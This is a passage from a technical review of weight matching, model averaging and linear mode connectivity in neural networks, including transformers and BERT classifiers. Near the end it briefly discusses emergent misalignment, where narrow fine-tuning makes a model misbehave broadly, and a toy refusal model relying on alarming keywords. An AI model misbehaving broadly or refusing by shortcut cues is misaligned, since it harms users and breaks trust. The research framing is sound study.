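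The middle term makes the problem difficult because the rows of B₂ belong to the second hidden layer and its columns to the first, so the value of any pairing in one layer depends on the pairing in the other. A network with a single hidden layer has no such term, and solving one assignment problem gives the exact answer. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches networks of this kind by joining each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and pairing the vectors. To compare many training runs at once, it matches each run to the average of all of them, recomputes the average and repeats.

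Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best match is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses the quadratic assignment problem, a well-known hard problem of finding the permutation P that minimizes ⟨PCPᵀ, D⟩ for given matrices C and D. They add a large multiple of the identity to C and subtract it from D. In the resulting matching problem, any solution with two different permutations scores worse than every solution with P₁ = P₂. An algorithm that always found the best match would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment problem.

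They settle for an approximation. If all permutations but one are held fixed, the remaining one is again an ordinary assignment problem. For a network with L weight matrices, the algorithm, a form of coordinate descent, is:

```
set every P_k to the identity  (P_0 and P_L always stay the identity)
repeat
    for each hidden layer k, in random order
        S   = A_k P_(k-1) B_kᵀ  +  A_(k+1)ᵀ P_(k+1) B_(k+1)
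        P_k = the pairing with the highest total score in S
until a full pass changes nothing
```

The first part of S compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights, both with the neighbouring layers in their current order. Every change raises the total score and the number of permutations is finite, so the algorithm must stop. On one graphics processor, it took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 194 seconds for a very wide image network. In a few tests where B was a randomly reordered copy of A, it recovered the exact permutation in three or four passes.

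Repeated passes through the layers can improve the match. Ainsworth and colleagues give an example of two small networks, A and B, that both return roughly their input. The signal runs through the first neuron of each hidden layer in A and through the second in B, but the incoming weights of the first hidden layer are 1 and 1 + ε in both, where ε is tiny. A method that goes through the layers once, looking only at incoming weights, leaves B's neurons in their original order, and the averaged network returns about half its input. Coordinate descent may also leave the first layer unchanged initially, but the outgoing weights make it swap the neurons in the second layer, and on the next pass it swaps those in the first. The averaged network then returns almost exactly its input. Restricting the algorithm to one pass on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, left the averaged model with about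 7% accuracy instead of 51%.

Jordan and colleagues point out that layers adding to the same residual stream must share one permutation, just as they must share one rotation.

### Learning the match from the loss

Neither method checks whether the averaged model works. Learned matching does, by looking for the permutation π that minimises the loss of the average, L(½(A + π(B))). A permutation can't change by a small amount, so this loss has no useful gradient with respect to π. Ainsworth and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator:

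1. Keep a set of freely adjustable weights, which start as a copy of A's.
2. Find the reordering of B closest to these free weights, using the coordinate descent above.
3. Average that reordered B with A and compute the loss on a batch of training data.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss, and apply it to the free weights as if step 2 had not happened.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The free weights only guide the search, and the method returns a true reordering of B. Since the free weights start at A, the first reordering is the weight-matching solution, and training then tries to improve on it. This takes a lot of compute because every training step includes a search for the nearest reordering. In tests by Ainsworth and colleagues, the method gave the best averages, though by a fairly small margin.

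### Rotations and attention heads

Transformers have more symmetries to search. Theus and colleagues first move the learned gains of the normalisation layers into the neighbouring matrices, as do Li and Shen (2026) in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Both methods then fit one rotation for the residual stream, pair the attention heads in each layer, and reorder the feed-forward neurons by weight matching. These steps affect one another, so they can be repeated.

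Fitting the rotation is an orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let R_A and R_B be tables whose rows are corresponding vectors in the two models' residual streams, such as the embeddings of the same tokens. The task is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖R_A − R_B Q‖². The solution uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product XΣYᵀ, where X and Y have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. If

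R_Bᵀ R_A = XΣYᵀ, then Q = XYᵀ.

The distance is smallest when the trace of QᵀR_BᵀR_A (the sum of its diagonal entries) is largest. That trace equals the trace of Σ(YᵀQᵀX). Because YᵀQᵀX is orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1, so the trace cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. Choosing Q = XYᵀ makes YᵀQᵀX the identity, and the trace then equals that sum.

For example, suppose two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in B. A quarter-turn maps B's vectors exactly onto A's, but reordering the coordinates can't, because it leaves the minus sign in place. Theus and colleagues saw this difference in small vision transformers, where repeated rounds of weight matching with rotations kept lowering the loss barrier until about the fifth round, while permutations of the residual stream brought no significant improvement.

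The method must then pair the heads before it can compare their individual matrices, since the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. It therefore compares the products that those coordinates cannot affect, M = W_QᵀW_K and N = W_O W_V. The cost of pairing head i of A with head j of B is

‖M_i(A) − M_j(B)‖² + ‖N_i(A) − N_j(B)‖²,

with B's products already in the rotated coordinates. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the cheapest pairing. In models with grouped-query attention, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) pairs the groups that share keys and values first, and then the query heads within each group.

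With rotary positions, which most current language models use, M describes a head's scores only at distance zero, when a token attends to itself. Two heads with the same M can still differ at other distances, so comparing M is a less complete way to match heads in these models.

Averaging the weights also requires the coordinates inside each pair of heads to agree. Tran and colleagues look for the invertible matrix U that minimises

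‖W_Q(A) − U W_Q(B)‖² + ‖W_K(A) − (Uᵀ)⁻¹ W_K(B)‖².

They first solve the problem for orthogonal U, which has a closed-form solution, and then improve that solution by gradient descent. With rotary position embeddings, the problem splits into a separate search over one number for each two-dimensional plane. They find a separate matrix for the values and outputs in the same way. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) describes a simpler scheme by Rinaldi and colleagues for vision transformers, which only reorders the coordinates inside each head and so does not use most of this freedom.

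Tran and colleagues tested both steps on models with four heads per layer, retraining only the first attention layer. Four heads have 24 possible orders, and the chosen order ranked between second and fifth on average by loss barrier. Reordering the heads without the internal matrices that align their coordinates left roughly 60% to 90% of the original barrier, compared with about 10% for the full method.

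Learned matching can also be used for these symmetries. Theus and colleagues start from the weight-matching solution and adjust the rotation and the permutations by gradient descent on the loss of models near the midpoint. This took 5 passes over the data for vision transformers that had been trained for 150. Without the weight-matching solution as a starting point, a positive barrier remained even after 15 passes.

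The permutations hardly changed during this training, and most of the gain came from small corrections to the rotation. Li and Shen likewise found that training changed none of the permutations, so they keep those fixed and learn only the continuous symmetries. On large pretrained models, weight matching alone barely lowered the barrier and sometimes raised it, while learned matching from the same starting point removed most of it. Li and Shen also transform both models instead of only B. This adds no new possible alignments, because any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single one applied to B, but it seems to make the search easier.

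| Method | Needs | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Both models and a set of inputs | A run over the inputs, then one assignment per layer | Best pairing for its own score in every layer |
| Weight matching of neurons | Weights only | Seconds to minutes in the published tests | Stops, but perhaps at a poor solution; exact with one hidden layer |
| Procrustes fitting | Corresponding vectors from both models | One singular value decomposition | Best rotation for those vectors |
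| Learned matching | Weights, data and gradients | A short training run | None |

### What weight matching brings together

In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found that weight matching can make the loss barrier between two models small without making the models nearly identical. In their tests, it reduced the distance between the models by only about 7% for two image networks, VGG11 and ResNet20, and by 18% to 20% for simpler networks. They also estimated the barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss around each endpoint, which should be accurate if the models are close. For ResNet20, this estimate was 7.5, but the measured barrier was 0.17.

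Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The two directions are called singular vectors. Reordering neurons permutes the entries of the singular vectors but leaves the singular values unchanged, so it cannot bring two models' singular values closer together. This matters little because separately trained networks had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers.

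The two models differ in their singular directions. In the weight-matching objective, the agreement between a singular component of model A and one of model B counts in proportion to the product of their singular values, so the strongest components dominate the choice of permutation. Ito and colleagues measured this agreement with a score that is 1 when all directions coincide. Matching raised the score from almost 0, and it was clearly higher among components whose singular value exceeded 30% of the largest, though it reached at most about 0.2 for VGG11 and ResNet20. The inputs to the hidden layers also lie mostly along the strong directions, so the averaged layer treats typical inputs much as the originals do. The weaker directions remain largely unmatched, so there is no particular reason to expect a behaviour that depends on them to survive averaging.

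Activation matching gave similar results. Learning the match with a loss-based search also produced small barriers, but it hardly changed the distance between the models and left the singular vectors of the two image networks almost unrelated. Ito and colleagues also matched two models, B and C, separately to a third model, A. The barrier between B and C was smaller with weight matching than with the loss-based search, although neither method had compared B and C directly. A learned match may therefore be specific to the pair of models it was trained on.

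### Local optima and inexact matches

Coordinate descent stops when changing any single layer no longer improves the score, but changing two layers together might still improve it. Tran and colleagues write that no principled method exists for certifying that a weight match is the best one. Singular values give a lower limit on the distance between two matrices, since no reordering can bring the matrices closer than the distance between their lists of singular values. But those lists are nearly the same for separately trained networks, so the limit is close to zero and gives little information about whether a better match exists.

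A large distance remaining after matching is weak evidence that two models differ, even if their symmetries are fully known, because the algorithm may have missed the right permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues list cases where their methods fail, including narrow networks, networks early in training and some learning rates. The methods also fail on ConvNeXt, an image architecture with few permutation symmetries.

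Soft permutations, which mix neurons, give up exact equivalence to get a better average. Take the earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose incoming weights are 1 and −1. A soft permutation that replaces each neuron with an equal mixture of both gives incoming weights of 0 and 0, and the network then outputs 0 for every input. (Splitting one ReLU neuron into two weaker copies of itself is safe. The trouble comes from mixing different neurons.)

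Theus and colleagues found that soft permutations often improved the averaged model, but the transformed B was generally no longer equivalent to the original. Training on points along the whole line instead of near the midpoint kept B closer to its original function, but the averaged model improved less.

### Why matched averages can still fail, and REPAIR

Even a good match can produce a poor average. Jordan and colleagues traced one cause to the variance of the activations, meaning how much a neuron's output changes from one input to another. In the first layer, a neuron of the averaged model computes, before its activation function, the mean of the two original neurons' values. If these have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

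(½ + ½ρ) × the original variance.

Matched neurons typically had a correlation of only about 0.4, so averaging them leaves about 70% of the variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance appears to compound with depth. If every layer kept 70%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. In an averaged network with 35 layers, Jordan and colleagues found that the last layers gave almost the same output for every input.

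A correction called REPAIR rescales and shifts each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. For a first-layer neuron with correlation ρ = 0.4 between the two networks, the scale factor is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. A fast version computes the factors from the original networks alone but is only approximate in deeper layers. The exact version runs about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network, measures each neuron's statistics and builds the correction into the weights. For two matched copies of ResNet18, an image classifier, it raised the accuracy of the average from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the originals' 95.5%. On the harder ImageNet dataset, it raised the accuracy of an averaged ResNet50 from below 1% to 56.5%, about 20 percentage points short of the originals.

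The type of normalisation also affects how well the averaged network performs. BatchNorm, common in image networks, applies a fixed scale and shift once training is over, so it cannot compensate for the lost variance. LayerNorm rescales the activations for each input as the network runs. In one comparison of matched networks, the average reached 32.3% accuracy with BatchNorm and 90.3% with LayerNorm, and REPAIR raised both above 93%. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm, which helps to explain why they reported almost no barrier between matched image networks when earlier researchers had reported large ones. Transformers normalise in a similar way before each layer, which probably limits the problem.

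Unlike a symmetry, REPAIR changes what the averaged network computes, so a low barrier after REPAIR does not show that the straight line between the two matched models has low loss.

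## When matched models can be averaged without loss

The average of two trained models lies at the midpoint of the straight line between their weights, so it can be useless even when a curved path of low loss connects them. Researchers found the curved paths first. They later found that whether the straight path also has low loss depends on the models' training history, their width and the symmetries included in the match.

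### From curves to straight lines

Ainsworth and colleagues credit the idea to Freeman and Bruna, who proved in 2017 that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have a single basin of low loss in the limit of infinite width. In 2018 Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues found low-loss curves between practical networks. One way to build such a curve is to hold the two trained networks fixed, join them by two straight segments that meet at a bend, and train the bend until the loss is low along both segments. The bend is then a third trained network rather than a mixture of the other two, so the curve doesn't provide a way to merge them.

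Frankle and colleagues tested whether loss stays low along the straight line between the weights of two trained copies of a network. Copies that split at the start of training often had a barrier of higher loss between them, but copies that split after a short stretch of shared training usually ended up linearly connected. This left open the case of networks that share no training.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most solutions found by SGD belong to one set, whose networks can have their neurons reordered so that no loss barrier remains between any two of them. If this is right, separately trained networks look far apart mainly because their neurons are in different orders.

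Entezari and colleagues' own evidence was indirect. They compared the barriers between separately trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of a single network, and a statistical test detected no difference. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the result would be the same if there were several distinct families of solutions, with barriers both within and between them. Testing the idea directly requires finding the reordering. Entezari and colleagues tried simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time, but it ran for days and lowered the barriers only modestly. They reached linear connectivity only for networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

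### Wide image networks

Ainsworth and colleagues used the faster matching methods of Git Re-Basin to remove the loss barrier between MNIST networks with three hidden layers. The averaged network had a lower test loss than either original.

CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was harder. Matched networks of two standard architectures, VGG-16 and ResNet20, still had a barrier between them at normal width. The barrier shrank as the layers got wider, and between very wide ResNet20s it reached zero, the first such result for separately trained networks of this type. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that the required width was 32 times normal for ResNet20 and 4 times normal for VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet50s of normal width by 67% but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that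 wider networks would remove the rest.

They also merged two ResNet20s trained on different parts of CIFAR-100. One network was trained on 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the other network had the reverse. The merged network had a lower test loss than both, but it did not beat them on accuracy, and it performed worse than a network trained on all the data. It was better calibrated than the two original networks, meaning that its predicted probabilities were closer to how often it was right. A merge can therefore be "without loss" when measured by test loss but not when measured by accuracy, or the reverse.

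### A pair that no reordering can connect

The conjecture covers solutions that SGD finds, and this restriction is necessary. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks by hand for a task with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The right answer is "yes" when x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Both networks have two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons:

| | First layer | Second layer |
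|---|---|---|
| A | h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(1 − h₁), ReLU(h₂) |
| B | h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 1) | ReLU(h₁), ReLU(1 − h₂) |

Since 1 − x₁ and x₂ + 1 are never negative here, the second layer of each network produces ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂). Each network outputs the negative of their sum, and an output of at least 0 counts as "yes". A and B therefore give the same output for every input in the task.

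Now we average the two networks. A's first-layer neurons have the weights (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and B's have (1, 0) and (0, 1). In this order all the averages are zero, so the merged network ignores its input. If we swap B's two first-layer neurons, the averages are (−½, ½) and (½, −½), so both neurons depend only on the difference x₁ − x₂. The inputs (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) have the same difference, but the right answer is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. The first layer has only these two orders, and reordering the second layer can't recover the lost information.

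A separates positive from negative x₂ in its first layer and positive from negative x₁ in its second, while B does this in the opposite order. Permutation can't align the two networks because it moves neurons only within a layer. Ainsworth and colleagues think the same construction would also work inside larger networks, such as residual networks in which some layers pass their input on unchanged. They conclude that connectivity comes from how training picks solutions and that the architecture alone does not guarantee it.

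### Small transformers

Transformers need more than permutations. Theus and colleagues trained vision transformers with six layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of width 256, using four random seeds for each of the two CIFAR datasets. They also trained two small language models of the GPT-2 type on BookCorpus, a collection of books. These had six layers and a residual stream of width 512. The loss barriers on test data were:

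| Matching method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in the symmetry allowed for the residual stream, and only rotations remove the barrier between the vision transformers. A researcher who tried only permutations would have concluded that these models are not linearly connected.

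For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 remains. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity is e raised to the loss, so perplexity at the worst point on the line is about 1.5 times (e^0.41) what the endpoint losses would suggest. The ratio is almost 5 with weight matching alone and nearly 80 with no matching. The result comes from a single pair of models.

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters on five text datasets, with five seeds each, and matched them with the method of Theus and colleagues. For models trained with AdamW, the barrier on the straight line was between 0.26 and 0.45, depending on the dataset. It was 0.34 on BookCorpus, so the remaining barrier that Theus and colleagues found was not peculiar to the one pair they tested.

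Adding one trained bend to the path reduced these barriers to between 0.04 and 0.06. The matched language models thus resemble the image networks of 2018 in that a low-loss curve joins them, but their average is clearly worse than either model.

Tran and colleagues varied how much of the network differed between the two models. They reset part of a trained transformer to random weights, retrained only that part, repeated this with other seeds, and matched the resulting models. When only the first attention layer differed, the models were linearly connected in every setting, including GPT-2 and Llama models on large text datasets. The same was generally true when all the attention layers or the whole first transformer layer differed, with an exception on ImageNet.

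When Tran and colleagues reset the whole model, they found connectivity only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or on three text datasets (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), although they tried many head orders and seeds. They suggest that larger data and models make the loss landscape too complex for straight low-loss paths.

A simpler explanation may be that the frozen layers in the partial experiments fix the coordinates of the residual stream, so both models must use the same ones, whereas resetting the whole model lets each training run settle on its own rotation. The matching method of Tran and colleagues uses only the weights and seems to leave out this rotation. Including it accounts for much of the improvement in the results of Theus and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also included it, used the same three text datasets, and found barriers of 0.26 to 0.45 for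 AdamW. Their models also fail to connect, but the barriers are small enough that a better search might still remove them.

### Why a failed match proves little

One good match shows that two models can be connected, but showing that they cannot requires ruling out every possible match. This was feasible for the hand-built pair because the units in each hidden layer can be ordered in only two ways. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width.

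Their own search found no linear connectivity between networks early in training, which misleadingly suggested that the barrier disappears only gradually as training goes on. But Benzing and colleagues showed in 2022 that even untrained networks can be connected if one trains them, finds the permutation that matches the trained networks, and applies it to the starting weights. The right permutation existed from the start, but the early weights contained too little information for the search to find it.

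The results for narrow networks on CIFAR-10 are ambiguous for the same reason. Either the search missed a good permutation, or separately trained narrow networks differ in a way that no permutation can undo. Ainsworth and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suspecting that the layers of such networks are related by more general linear maps, which become permutations only at infinite width.

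### Wide networks that need no matching

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* tests the usual explanation for the effect of width, that a wide layer offers more permutations to choose from, by averaging separately trained networks without permuting them. The accuracy of the averaged network still rises steadily with width until it is close to that of the originals. For ResNet20 at 32 times its normal width, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without matching and by 5.1 points after weight matching. For VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the drops were 1.3 and 7.0 points. These are means of three merges with a large spread, so they don't show that matching is harmful, but matching clearly wasn't necessary. Accuracy also stayed high under random permutations.

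A variant of the two-neuron network shows how this can happen. Give the network four hidden neurons. Let A use only the first two and B only the last two:

| Network | Weights into the neurons | Weights out of the neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | x |
| B | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | x |
| Average | ½, −½, ½, −½ | ½, −½, ½, −½ | x/2 |

The average contains both networks side by side. Averaging halves the weights into and out of each neuron, so each network contributes a quarter of its original output. Together they produce x/2, which is half the correct output, x.

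In a network with L layers of weights, the output at the midpoint is (½)^L times the sum of the two original outputs if the active neurons of the two models barely overlap and each model's weights produce almost no output when applied to the other's activations. In the experiments, very wide networks came close to meeting both conditions because only a small share of their neurons contribute much. The merged network then acts like an ensemble, combining the outputs of the two models, but its output is too small.

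Shrinking all of a classifier's final scores by the same factor doesn't change the chosen class, but it makes the probabilities too even, which raises the loss. In the experiments, multiplying the scores by one constant, fitted on a fifth of the test data, corrected this. The loss barrier for the wide ResNet20s was 0.09 with this correction and remained substantial without it.

The effect depends on strong weight decay, which encourages networks to use few directions. When the weight decay coefficient was 0.0001 instead of 0.003, averaging failed for both VGG-11 and ResNet20, even at large widths. All the experiments used small image datasets, so they provide no evidence that ordinary language models are wide enough to be averaged this way.

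### Networks built without symmetries

If permutations were the only obstacle to averaging, networks without permutation symmetry should need no matching. Lim and colleagues built such networks in 2024 by fixing some of each neuron's incoming weights at random constants, in a different pattern for each neuron, and training the rest. Neurons in these networks can't be swapped because the fixed weights stay where they are. Some of the networks could be averaged without matching.

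In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) found that unmatched averaging worked only when the fixed weights were large, and for ResNets only to some degree. They trained eight pairs of each kind of network on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Removing the symmetry was not what made unmatched averaging work, because setting the fixed weights to zero, which removes some connections, also removed the symmetry but still gave poor unmatched averages. Matching then helped about as much as it does for ordinary networks.

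The reason lies in the data. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and one neuron is connected only to x₁ and another only to x₂. On this data, each neuron can compute exactly what the other computes, though the two are not interchangeable for arbitrary inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar enough to have nearly this effect.

Now suppose x₂ is always a tenth of x₁. The second neuron can still do the first one's job, but it needs a weight ten times as large. Weight decay favours small weights, so training will tend to give the job to the first neuron in every run. Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable when separate training runs consistently give them the same jobs. They measure how firmly a job is tied to a neuron by how much the squared size of the weights would grow if two neurons swapped jobs.

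Large fixed weights make it hard for neurons to swap roles, but only if the data vary in enough independent directions. With few directions, some neurons inevitably have similar fixed weights and can swap roles easily. In one test of networks with 64 hidden neurons and large fixed weights, averaging unmatched models lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 directions, 15.7 points with 8 directions and 6.1 points with 32, based on two pairs of models for each.

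In a second test, the only fixed weights were zeros. The data consisted of two random numbers, each copied into up to ten of 20 input positions. Averaging worked when each number appeared once, because a neuron without a connection to that position could not use the number. It failed when there were many copies.

Fixed weights can make a network identifiable, but weights large enough to give every neuron a stable role also limit what the neurons can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, a two-layer ReLU network cannot approximate certain functions well. For ordinary networks, these results mean that a complete list of exact symmetries may still omit changes that matter on real data.

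### The choice of optimiser

Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the update to each weight matrix close to orthogonal. A matrix trained with AdamW tends to have a few singular values much larger than the rest, while Muon spreads them more evenly. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, measures how even they are. In one comparison between 50-million-parameter models, it was about 61 for AdamW and 140 for Muon.

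Permutations and rotations preserve singular values, so they cannot perfectly match the two models' feed-forward matrices, whose singular values differ. Low-loss paths between the models still exist. Along one path with a single trained bend, the loss was 3.51 at the AdamW model, at most 3.55 at the points reported, and 3.48 at the Muon model. The stable rank rose steadily from the AdamW model to the Muon model.

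After learned matching, the straight-line barrier between two models trained with Muon was 0.18 to 0.43. On all five datasets, this was slightly lower than the barrier between two models trained with AdamW, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds.

In theory the optimiser can matter more. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a wide enough network with one hidden layer, the solutions within a given optimiser's limits on the weights form a connected set. AdamW limits the largest single weight, and Muon limits the largest singular value. Zhang and colleagues also construct a problem for a network with two hidden neurons in which the AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate regions of zero loss. Any path between the regions, even a curved one, passes through a point where the loss is at least ½.

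Ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. Ainsworth and colleagues report that they could not connect MNIST networks when the learning rate was too low with SGD or too high with Adam.

### Averaging more than two models

Entezari and colleagues make the strong conjecture that one fixed reordering of each model in a set linearly connects all of them at once. Checking pairs is a weak test of this, because models B and C can each be linearly connected to A after being matched to it and still have a barrier between them.

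Ainsworth and colleagues tested something close to this with a method that matches each model in turn to the average of the others until the matches stop changing. They merged five MNIST networks whose test losses ranged from 0.111 to 0.153. The merged network had a test loss of 0.073, but its accuracy was 98.3%, slightly below the originals' 98.5% to 98.7%. They also merged 32 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. The result was about as well calibrated as an ensemble of all 32 and needed a fraction of the compute.

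A good average of five models is stronger evidence for a common basin than a good average of two, though it doesn't show that every mixture of the five performs well. The five-model result also comes from an easy task. Theus and colleagues matched only pairs of transformers and left larger groups to future work.

### Language models of current size

The zero barriers reported for separately trained transformers come from small vision models. Learned matching leaves a barrier of a few tenths in language models with about 30 million parameters, which are less than 1/2,000 the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. These results do not show that separately pretrained language models of current size can be averaged without loss. Learned matching also requires suitable data and a training run, so it cannot be done with the two weight files alone.

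Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of several separate networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and activates only the highest-scoring ones. Reordering the experts together with the router's weights is a symmetry, so matching two models requires pairing their experts before pairing the neurons inside them. Even eight experts can be ordered in 40,320 ways in each layer.

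Averaging also mixes the two routers. A small change in a router's scores can activate a different expert, so the output can jump at some points on the line even if every expert has a good match. The language models that Theus, Tran, Zhang and their colleagues tested were all dense, meaning they use every feed-forward neuron for every token, so their barriers may be a poor guide to those of mixture-of-experts models.

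## What a loss barrier does and does not say about behaviour

Researchers use loss barriers to tell whether two models can be averaged, but barriers do not in general show whether the models solve a task in the same way. Some researchers use them as evidence of this too. Among very small networks, however, some pairs solve a task in the same way despite a barrier, and others solve it differently without one.

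Two networks that differ only in the rescaling of a ReLU neuron compute the same function but can still have a loss barrier between them. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that the barrier between solutions related by a symmetry can be arbitrarily large.

Conversely, two models can behave differently even when there is no loss barrier between them. Suppose a model should output 1 to refuse a request and 0 to answer it. Let x₁ be 1 if the request is dangerous and x₂ be 1 if it contains an alarming word such as "bomb", and suppose the two always agree in the training data. Model A outputs x₁ and model B outputs x₂. Every mixture (1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂ is then correct on all the training data, so the barrier is zero. But B refuses a harmless question about bomb disposal and answers a dangerous request phrased without alarming words, while A gets both right.

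### Text classifiers that fall into clusters

The best-known evidence that barriers track real differences comes from small language models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained 100 copies on MNLI (judging whether one sentence implies another), 100 on QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and 48 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and those trained on the same task differed only in their random seeds.

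Diagnostic tests can reveal shortcuts that don't show up in ordinary test scores. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that relies only on word overlap will predict that it does. HANS, a diagnostic set for MNLI models, contains many such pairs.

For every pair of models on a task, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on 512 ordinary examples at intervals of one tenth along the straight line between the two models. They then computed the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5, falls to 0.1, rises to 0.3, falls to 0.1 again and ends at 0.5. The usual barrier, measured between the ends, is 0, but the convexity gap is 0.2 because the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3 between the two low points.

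Grouping the models by this gap gave two clusters per task. The scores below are accuracy for MNLI and, for the other two tasks, F1 and the Matthews correlation, which both have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Ordinary test: larger cluster | Ordinary test: smaller cluster | Diagnostic test: larger cluster | Diagnostic test: smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
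| QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI result is the strongest. The 12 models in the smaller cluster are almost as accurate as the others on ordinary examples but mistake word overlap for entailment far more often. Even the larger cluster scores below chance on the diagnostic pairs, and its models tend to use a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any of its grammatical parts. On QQP, the ordinary test separates the clusters better than the diagnostic one, so the clusters may reflect general quality more than strategy. The smaller CoLA cluster contains only one model.

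Reordered neurons probably don't explain these barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues within each attention head, the best order they found was the existing one. This is plausible for models that share an ancestor, although the methods may have missed a better permutation. The distance between two models' weights also predicted their diagnostic scores well, so it is unclear how much the barrier adds to that prediction.

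They also found curved paths of nearly constant ordinary loss from MNLI models that relied on word overlap to models that relied on it less. Performance on the diagnostic pairs worsened along these paths, so even a path with almost no rise in ordinary loss can pass through models that behave worse.

### Later tests of the link

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Juneja and colleagues found barriers of similar size between fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, but the copies did not form clear clusters, and they did better on HANS. They suggested that longer pretraining might remove the split.

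Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that longer pretraining can make barriers larger. They made a small change to one of two identical networks, trained both on the same data in the same order, and measured the barrier between the trained networks. Among BERT checkpoints, the one pretrained longest (2 million steps) produced the largest barriers on two of the fine-tuning tasks. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, an open language model, less stable when fine-tuned on maths problems. These results confirm that barriers arise between language models with a shared ancestor, but they don't show that those models use different strategies.

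In image networks, changing a single weight at the start of training caused a barrier, and weight matching did not lower it. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks probably differ in function, but acknowledge that a search using more compute might find a better permutation.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked for alternative solutions in a setting closer to safety, emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. It varied the learning schedule for one such task and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The result covers only one task, but it gives no sign of the split that Juneja and colleagues found on MNLI, where equally ordinary training runs ended in clusters with different behaviour.

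### Models that rely on different cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tried to generalise the link. They describe each input by separate attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. A model is invariant to an attribute if changing it at random does not raise the model's loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same attributes. This definition depends on behaviour on altered inputs, so two models can satisfy it with quite different internal computations.

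According to the paper's first proposition, a model that is invariant to changes in each of two attributes is also invariant to changes in both at once, so testing attributes one at a time is enough. This relies on the assumption that attributes vary independently. Suppose instead that three cues always agree in the data and a model predicts whatever most of them indicate. Scrambling any one cue has no effect because the other two still agree, but scrambling two can change the prediction.

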